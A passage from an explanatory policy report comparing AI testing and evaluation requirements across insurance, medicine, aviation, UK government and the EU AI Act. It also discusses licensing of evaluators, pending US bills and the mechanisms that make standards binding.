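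Licensing would also support ethical conduct. An evaluator who hides a serious fault to please a client could lose the right to work. The same threat can protect an honest employee who is told to drop a finding, because they could answer that they would lose their licence if they obeyed. But a law against retaliation can protect people who report problems whether or not they are licensed. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, has asked for legal protection for independent evaluators.

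Opponents can reply that nobody yet knows what a license should require. Brown would build accreditation before any other part of the profession, but he also says there are no hard standards for sufficient testing. Rules written now could require methods that are useless for next year's systems, and a licensing body might take years to change them.

Requiring a licence could also exclude useful critics. The Stanford researchers who found a gap in OpenAI's account of its hallucination test did not need permission to investigate. If only licensed firms could test AI systems, academics, journalists and security researchers might have to stop testing or risk prosecution.

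Licensing might benefit large firms most. One auditor complained to Groves and colleagues in an interview that the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires audits of very large online platforms, made the work so demanding that the biggest accounting and consulting firms had largely taken over the market. A small specialist may understand language models better than those firms but not be able to afford the lawyers and paperwork that a licence requires.

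The best compromise is to let anyone test an AI model and publish the results, but require a developer that needs an official evaluation to use a licensed firm. This would avoid silencing outside researchers. Financial auditing has a similar rule, under which anybody may analyse a company's published accounts but only an authorised auditor can sign the audit report that the law requires. Large firms could still dominate the official work, so a regulator should license firms for particular kinds of testing instead of requiring every evaluator to cover everything.

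### The proposals in Congress

Under a June 2026 discussion draft of an American bill, the Great American AI Act, the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, would have licensed and overseen "independent verification organizations", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would also have barred developers from retaliating against whistleblowers.

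IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that the draft would have required large developers to undergo audits twice a year and given the verifiers a liability shield. A shield would encourage firms to enter the market, but it would also give them less reason to be careful. Congress could limit this problem by protecting only verifiers who followed published standards of practice.

The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that the government should license private verifiers instead of paying CAISI to run the tests, because the tests do not exist yet. This is a reason to let several organisations try to invent them. But it also makes licensing harder, because CAISI would have to judge a firm's competence at tests that nobody had designed.

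In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, whose requirements depend on a developer's size and include independent audits (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

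Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would regulate evaluators more lightly. They would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. AI developers could pay them if the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind the bill lists would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

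Registration would identify the evaluators to the government, but unlike a licence it would not establish that they were competent. The ban on payment for particular results is useful, although a developer could still choose a friendlier evaluator next time. The 72-hour deadline starts too late and should run from the discovery of an imminent danger. METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 lasted eleven weeks, and an evaluator who found such a danger in the second week of a project like that should not be free to wait until the end to report it.

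Safety advocates also criticised the draft for other reasons. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft did not include everything the company would like to see in law. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company had promised to rewrite part of the bill. That promise concerned the wording on state laws, not the lack of a licence.

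None of the main proposals in Congress had become law by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. A revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so evaluators would have no federal limit to test against. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. That would avoid the question of licensing private firms to do the testing, but the government would still have to find competent evaluators and decide how to check their work.

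### Does a certificate predict good testing?

No published study shows that certified AI testers find more faults than uncertified ones, or that accredited firms do better work than their competitors. The case for these schemes rests on the reasonable idea that people who have studied a subject, and firms that have opened their procedures to inspection, will probably make fewer basic mistakes. But a certificate could also attract beginners while the best testers are too busy to apply.

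Researchers could fairly easily test whether certified testers find more faults than uncertified testers with similar experience. They could give both groups the same AI system, containing 20 planted faults, and count how many each person found. If certified testers found 12 on average and the others 10, with a standard deviation of 4 in each group, a study with 63 people per group would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researchers should also count false alarms, since a tester who reports everything as a fault will find all 20. The organisations that sell certificates are well placed to pay for the study, but somebody else should run it.

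Until then, the insurer can use credentials to make a shortlist and then test the candidates itself. Its staff could plant ten faults in a copy of an old release, such as a setting that drops the last pages of long files, and the insurer could pay each firm to examine that copy. If the pass mark is seven faults, a good firm that finds 80% of such faults will pass about 88% of the time, and a weak one that finds 40% will pass about 5% of the time, assuming that it finds each fault independently of the others. The contract should then name the people who did the trial, so that the firm cannot send a different team for the real work.

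## How do the requirements differ between sectors, and what makes them bind?

An insurer can largely decide for itself how thoroughly to test its claims system, but an aircraft manufacturer has to satisfy a regulator before its product can fly. The table below lists American requirements for banking and medicine, European ones for aviation, and British ones for government.

| Sector | Who sets the scope | What record | Who reviews | What happens on breach |
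|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actuarial work | The actuary, using professional judgement | In the UK, enough for a competent reviewer; in the US, an actuary "should consider" keeping one | Another professional, if the actuary decides to ask one | Professional discipline |
| Banking | The bank | No enforceable minimum in the guidance on models | People with expertise, independence and standing | Nothing for ignoring the guidance; regulators can act on unsafe or unsound practices |
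| Accountancy | The client and the firm, using suitable criteria | A file that an experienced outsider can follow | An independent practitioner, whose firm other accountants inspect | Discipline, loss of licence or a lawsuit |
| Medicine | The manufacturer, by stating the intended use | Evidence in the application to the regulator | The FDA | No permission to sell; later, recall, seizure or an injunction |
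| Aviation | The manufacturer, starting from the severity of a failure | Evidence that links the tests to the safety assessment | The aviation authority | No approval to fly (the rules specific to AI are still proposals) |
| Security testing | The client and the testers, in rules of engagement | The evidence behind the testers' conclusions | CREST assesses accredited firms, but not each test | Loss of accreditation; prosecution for unauthorised access |
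| Government | The department | A test report and a record of final approval | The department's own board, and outsiders "where applicable" | Nothing under the testing framework itself |
| Frontier models | The developer, often in negotiation with the evaluator | Whatever the contract specifies; the public version may be redacted | Evaluators whom the developer invites | Mostly damage to reputation; EU law binds some developers |

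### Medicine: testing for a stated use

A company that wants to sell medical software must first state its intended use, which covers the patients, the users, the setting and the decision it informs. For example, the software might flag possible collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays so that emergency doctors see those patients sooner. Good results for adults would not let the company sell the software for use on newborn babies.

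*Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), sets out ten principles for such products. Test data should be independent of training data, and developers should look for hidden links between the two, such as shared patients, hospitals or equipment. The riskier the device, the more testing it needs on outside data. Testers should also assess how well the doctor and the software perform together. For the X-ray software, they would count how many collapsed lungs doctors find with its help and how often doctors follow a wrong alert. The principles are guidance, which the forum describes as a "call to action". IMDRF's April draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), builds on them to cover a device's whole life.

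The FDA was more specific in draft guidance of January 2025. It advised companies to keep test data away from the developers and, in general, to collect it at different sites from the development data. Otherwise the test can miss that a model has learned features of a clinic instead of signs of a disease. For example, if dermatologists at one clinic photograph suspicious moles next to a ruler, a model may learn to recognise rulers, and it would still pass a test on images from that clinic because they would contain the same rulers.

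A system that performs well for its developer can do badly elsewhere. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, cite the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. More than half of US hospitals used it, but it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

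The number of sites matters as well as the number of cases. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices that the FDA cleared up to 2023. Sample size was reported for 47% of them and location for 18%. Where these details were reported, the median sample was 300 and the median number of sites was four. If four hospitals each supplied 75 scans, and scans from the same hospital had a correlation of just 0.05, the formula that discounts repeated runs would reduce those 300 scans to about 64 effective cases.

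The FDA also asks how a company decided what the right answers were. It calls the best available version of the truth a *reference standard*. For a collapsed lung, this might be a CT scan or the agreement of three radiologists. If clinicians set the standard, the company should report how many there were, their qualifications, what information they had and how much they disagreed.

The FDA's draft is advice, but some of the law behind it is binding. The FDA's quality regulation has long required manufacturers of certain devices to validate them under actual or simulated conditions of use. A revision that took effect in February 2026 replaced most of the regulation's text with a reference to ISO 13485, an international quality management standard, which made the voluntary standard part of American law. However, the FDA generally does not check compliance with the regulation when it reviews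 applications under the 510(k) procedure, which most AI devices use.

### How much clinical evidence do AI devices have?

Under 510(k), a company has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, but it does not have to run a trial on patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for evidence on all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025 and could link only 34 to registered trials. Just three of those had a main outcome that directly concerned patients' health or daily lives, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function.

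The paper's title overstates this finding. The researchers relied on links in FDA summaries and automated searches for device names, so they could have missed trials registered under other names. Also, not every device needs a trial that counts deaths. For software that sharpens a scan, evidence that the sharper image is accurate may be enough. But in radiology the researchers found trials for only 3 of 1,059 devices, and missed links are unlikely to account for most of the rest.

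Devices without clinical testing also seem more likely to be recalled. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices. About 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

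This does not prove that validation would have prevented the recalls. Companies that test carefully may also design carefully, and users have more chances to find a fault in a widely sold device. Still, the most common reason for a recall was a diagnostic or measurement error, the kind of problem clinical testing should reveal.

### Do researchers follow the reporting guidelines?

Medical researchers have checklists for what a published study should contain. CONSORT-AI, from 2020, covers randomised trials of AI and adds 14 items to an older list of 37. TRIPOD+AI, from April 2024, covers studies of models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome, such as a patient's risk of dying. Both are guidance, but a journal can refuse papers that ignore them.

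Compliance with CONSORT-AI has a serious gap. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 65 trials and found that only 20% complied with the item on stating which version of the algorithm the researchers had used. The median trial complied with 90% of the items, but that score counted "not applicable" as compliance.

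Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, found a similar gap in 74 reports of newer trials, nearly all of which tested language models. Only 23% fully reported the version of the AI system used. None of the 72 reports that should have explained how the researchers handled poor-quality or missing inputs did so fully. Ko and colleagues marked more strictly than Martindale and colleagues, giving full credit only when a report answered every question under an item. The two sets of percentages therefore don't show whether reporting has improved.

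The checklist is part of the problem. CONSORT-AI predates the common use of language models in medicine, and it omits the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the settings used to generate answers. A trial report could therefore comply fully and still leave out details another team would need to repeat the trial.

The evidence on TRIPOD+AI is harder to interpret. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues, 2026) found that machine-learning studies met 28% of its requirements on average, while conventional statistical studies met 38% of those in the older TRIPOD list. But about 94% of the studies came out in 2020 or 2021, before TRIPOD+AI existed, so their authors could not have followed it. A review of models for oesophageal cancer, *Machine learning applications in predicting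 pharmacological treatment outcomes and responses*, reported median adherence of 65%.

Studies often don't report how they chose their sample size, even though researchers have known about this omission for decades. Partheniadis and colleagues found no study that fully reported its sample size calculation. *Mortality Risk Prediction Models for People With Kidney Failure* found none that reported considering sample size at all.

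Journals could probably improve reporting. In Martindale and colleagues' review, trials reported as using CONSORT-AI complied with a median of 96% of items, compared with 84% for trials whose papers mentioned no guideline. Careful authors may be more likely to use a checklist, so the difference could overstate its effect. Only two of the 52 journals required CONSORT-AI, and editors could ask every author for the AI system's version number with very little downside.

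### Aviation: more rigour for worse failures

Aviation engineers assign each function a development assurance level based on what would happen if it failed, from A for a failure that could cause a crash to E for one with no effect on safety. Under DO-178C, the main standard for software on aircraft, level A has 71 objectives and level D has 26. At level A, someone other than the developer must check the work for 30 objectives, compared with 5 at level C.

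Testing alone could not support aviation's safety claims. Regulators want a catastrophic failure to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the insurer's rule of dividing three by the number of clean cases, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without a failure to show this. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take more than 340 years to complete them. Engineers therefore also rely on evidence about how the software was written, and trace the code back to its requirements.

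Machine learning breaks that chain, because nobody writes the numerical values inside a neural network to meet a particular requirement. An industry committee has been working on a replacement since 2019. According to its August 2025 presentation on SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the draft standard treats the trained model and the data processing around it as one unit. The developer must produce evidence of both how that unit learned and how it performs, and the objectives become more demanding as the safety consequences of a failure become more severe.

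The committee has deliberately limited the first edition to models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in use. Developers cannot use it for functions above level C, the level at which a failure would be serious but should not destroy the aircraft. Regulators typically want such failures to be rarer than one in 100,000 flight hours. Showing that would take about 300,000 hours of testing without one, which is realistic, at least with simulators.

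This caution has drawbacks. The first edition also leaves out information security and human factors, although a pilot who trusts a wrong recommendation can turn a small software error into an accident. Separate groups are working on both subjects. The first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the target publication date has slipped from June to 31 December 2026, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114* page.

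EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, is taking a similar approach. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) says that assurance effort should match both the safety risk and how much people rely on the system. Its proposal of November 2025 would set general requirements for trustworthy AI. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that it would initially limit how critical an AI function can be, and would not allow models to keep learning while in operation. A second proposal will connect these requirements to the existing aviation rules.

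The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers and that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical work. The demand for understandable systems is reasonable, but a strict version could exclude a neural network that detects runways better than a person. Pilots also have an interest in keeping the authority that AI might take over.

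Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, objects on more technical grounds that EASA sets high-level objectives but gives developers limited guidance on turning assumptions about operations into evidence about a model. If a manufacturer says its runway detector works in light rain, someone has to decide how much rain counts as light, how it affects a camera image, and how many such images the training and test data need. Two manufacturers could make very different decisions and both claim to have met the objective.

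### The British government's framework

*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025) sets out a testing framework for the UK public sector. Boban chairs the government's community of software testers, and specialists from several departments reviewed the text. The framework has nine modules, covering data, function, fairness, explainability, resistance to attack, speed, integration with other systems, acceptance by users, and monitoring after launch. Departments decide how much of each module they need based on risk.

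Suppose a department uses AI to sort applications for disability support. Before launch, it should check that staff can override the system, reverse its decisions and switch it off, and it should be able to measure how long a shutdown takes. A test report then recommends whether to proceed, proceed with conditions or do more work. Senior staff make and record the decision. If the testers find a difference between groups that the department cannot remove, someone has to sign it off and give a reason.

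These are good practices, and most of the actuarial and banking guidance lacks a shutdown check. But Boban describes the framework both as a minimum baseline and as something departments can tailor to their own needs, which makes it hard to say that a department has fallen below the minimum.

The framework is also weak on independent review. It lists external assessors only "where applicable" and says that high-risk systems may need external audits. But a department saves money when it wrongly refuses support, just as the insurer does when it wrongly rejects claims, so the department's own board should not be the only body to examine such a system.

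Boban also suggests measuring how often staff override the system, and treats a high rate as a possible warning. A very low rate can also be a warning, as with the insurer's handlers.

The framework has no penalties of its own, but it refers departments to laws that bind them, including the Equality Act 2010. A department that ignored the fairness module could still lose a discrimination case under that Act.

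### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is much closer to product approval. For example, it classes software for ranking job applicants as high-risk, so a company that sells such software must test it before sale, against metrics and thresholds that the company set beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. The test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative. The company must include in its technical documentation test logs and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed, and keep this documentation for ten years after the product goes on the market.

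The company then carries out a conformity assessment, which means checking that the product and the company's quality management meet the Act's requirements. For recruitment software, the company does this itself, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. Some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, need an outside assessor called a notified body unless the provider has fully applied the relevant standards. AI built into regulated products generally goes through the assessment for that product. A provider that breaks its duties can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. (For small companies, the lower figure is the limit.)

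The Act is stricter about records than the American actuarial standard, but vague about results. It requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy without saying what level is appropriate for ranking job applicants.

Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, should supply some of the missing detail. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act (Data Protection Report, 2026). A company may prove compliance in another way, but few will want the extra expense and uncertainty. An international standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 does not create this presumption by itself.

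The EU has delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, partly so that companies have the standards before the duties apply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. An amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the duties for stand-alone systems would have started. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for those systems, which include recruitment software (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

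It would have been unfair to enforce vague duties before companies had the standards that explain them. But the delay means that job applicants in 2027 will have less protection than the EU originally promised. Most systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly, which gives companies a reason to launch early.

The Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to most aircraft systems. EASA is instead writing them into aviation rules through its own proposal.

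### What makes people comply

A standard binds people only if ignoring it has consequences for them. These can come from a profession, a regulator, a customer, an insurer, a court or investors.

*Professional discipline* threatens a person's career. In 2022, a British tribunal fined the accounting firm KPMG £14.4 million because staff had given inspectors false information about two audits, including that of the construction company Carillion. The tribunal also excluded a former partner from the accountancy body ICAEW for ten years. Discipline works well against misconduct like this, but it applies only to a profession's own members.

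*Licensing* lets a regulator stop a whole business. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of the car company Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian who had been hit by another vehicle. The state said the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise denied withholding video of the accident.

*Product approval* controls what a company may sell, and the regulator can keep monitoring products after approving them, as with the 60 recalled AI devices in Lee and colleagues' study. The regulator has the most leverage before launch, when a delay would hurt the company most and customers do not yet depend on the product.

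*Procurement* lets a large customer turn voluntary standards into conditions of sale. Since 2014, the British government has required suppliers for certain contracts that involve personal or sensitive information to hold Cyber Essentials, a basic security certificate. A government department could do the same for AI by refusing to buy any system that lacks a full test record. This needs no new law, but it affects only companies that want the contract.

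*Insurance* can make a false record expensive. In 2022, the American insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy, arguing that the customer had falsely claimed to use multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. The customer agreed to give up the policy. An insurer that covers AI errors could ask for test results, but it would need enough data on past losses to know which tests matter.

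*Liability in court* helps people who weren't consulted about the tests. In 2024, a Canadian small-claims tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. It held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. The passenger received about C$800, which was worth claiming only because the process was cheap. Many people whose insurance claims are wrongly rejected would never sue.

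*Market pressure* can act fastest, but it is erratic. In February 2023, Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after an advertisement for its Bard chatbot contained a factual error about a telescope. Investors were also worried about competition from Microsoft, so the mistake was not the only cause. Market pressure has little effect on a company whose errors customers and investors cannot see.

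False information played a part in the KPMG, Cruise and Travelers cases. This is one reason a detailed test record matters even when the standard behind it is vague. An enforcer will usually find it easier to prove that a company lied about a test than that 300 test cases were too few.

### Why the sectors differ

The severity and visibility of harm explain much of the difference between sectors. A plane crash kills many people at once, and investigators then spend months finding the cause. Wrongly rejecting an insurance claim harms one family, which may assume that the insurer was right. Even if the insurer's mistakes did more harm in total, no single event would prompt an investigation.

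The sectors also differ in who bears the cost of errors. Airlines and banks lose money through their own errors, so they have some reason to want strict testing, whereas the insurer and the benefits department can save money through theirs. Regulators therefore have more reason to be strict with the latter two, but the people who bear the cost of those errors are scattered and hard to organise.

Rules are easier to write when people know the right answer. Engineers can establish whether a runway was in front of the camera, and a later scan can often show whether a patient had a collapsed lung. Two experienced claims handlers may disagree about whether an insurance policy covers gradual damage. For frontier models, nobody has a reference standard for how dangerous a model could become when skilled people use it.

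These factors do not explain everything, because political choices and memories of past disasters also matter, and those memories fade. The harm from bad bank models was severe and visible in 2008, but in 2026 American regulators promised not to criticise banks for departing from their guidance on models.

### What would transfer

Medicine's rule of keeping test data separate from development data would transfer easily. The insurer already tests on claims from a year that its developers did not use. It could also test on claims from a region or sales channel that they have never seen, because claims sent through a broker may look quite different from those customers make by phone.

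Under EASA's rule for AI tools that aviation companies use in their work, a tool may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without that check, the company should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The insurer's system would not be exempt under this rule, because nobody looks at the payments it recommends, and handlers see its recommendation before they confirm a rejection, so their check is not independent. The insurer therefore could not cite its handlers' checks as a reason to test the system less.

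Requiring a regulator's approval before every launch would work badly outside medical devices. The FDA's list of AI devices took three decades to reach 1,357 entries, while ordinary companies may change the prompts in their claims, hiring and email systems every week. Regulators would do better to require prior approval only where errors are severe and the people harmed are unlikely to notice.

Aviation's limit on the first uses of a new technology would cost the insurer much less. The insurer could begin by letting the system recommend rejections only on claims below £1,000, where a mistake is unlikely to leave a family without a home. Handlers would decide larger claims unaided until the insurer had enough evidence from the small ones and had tested the system again on larger claims, because a claim for a collapsed roof is very different from one for a stolen bicycle.
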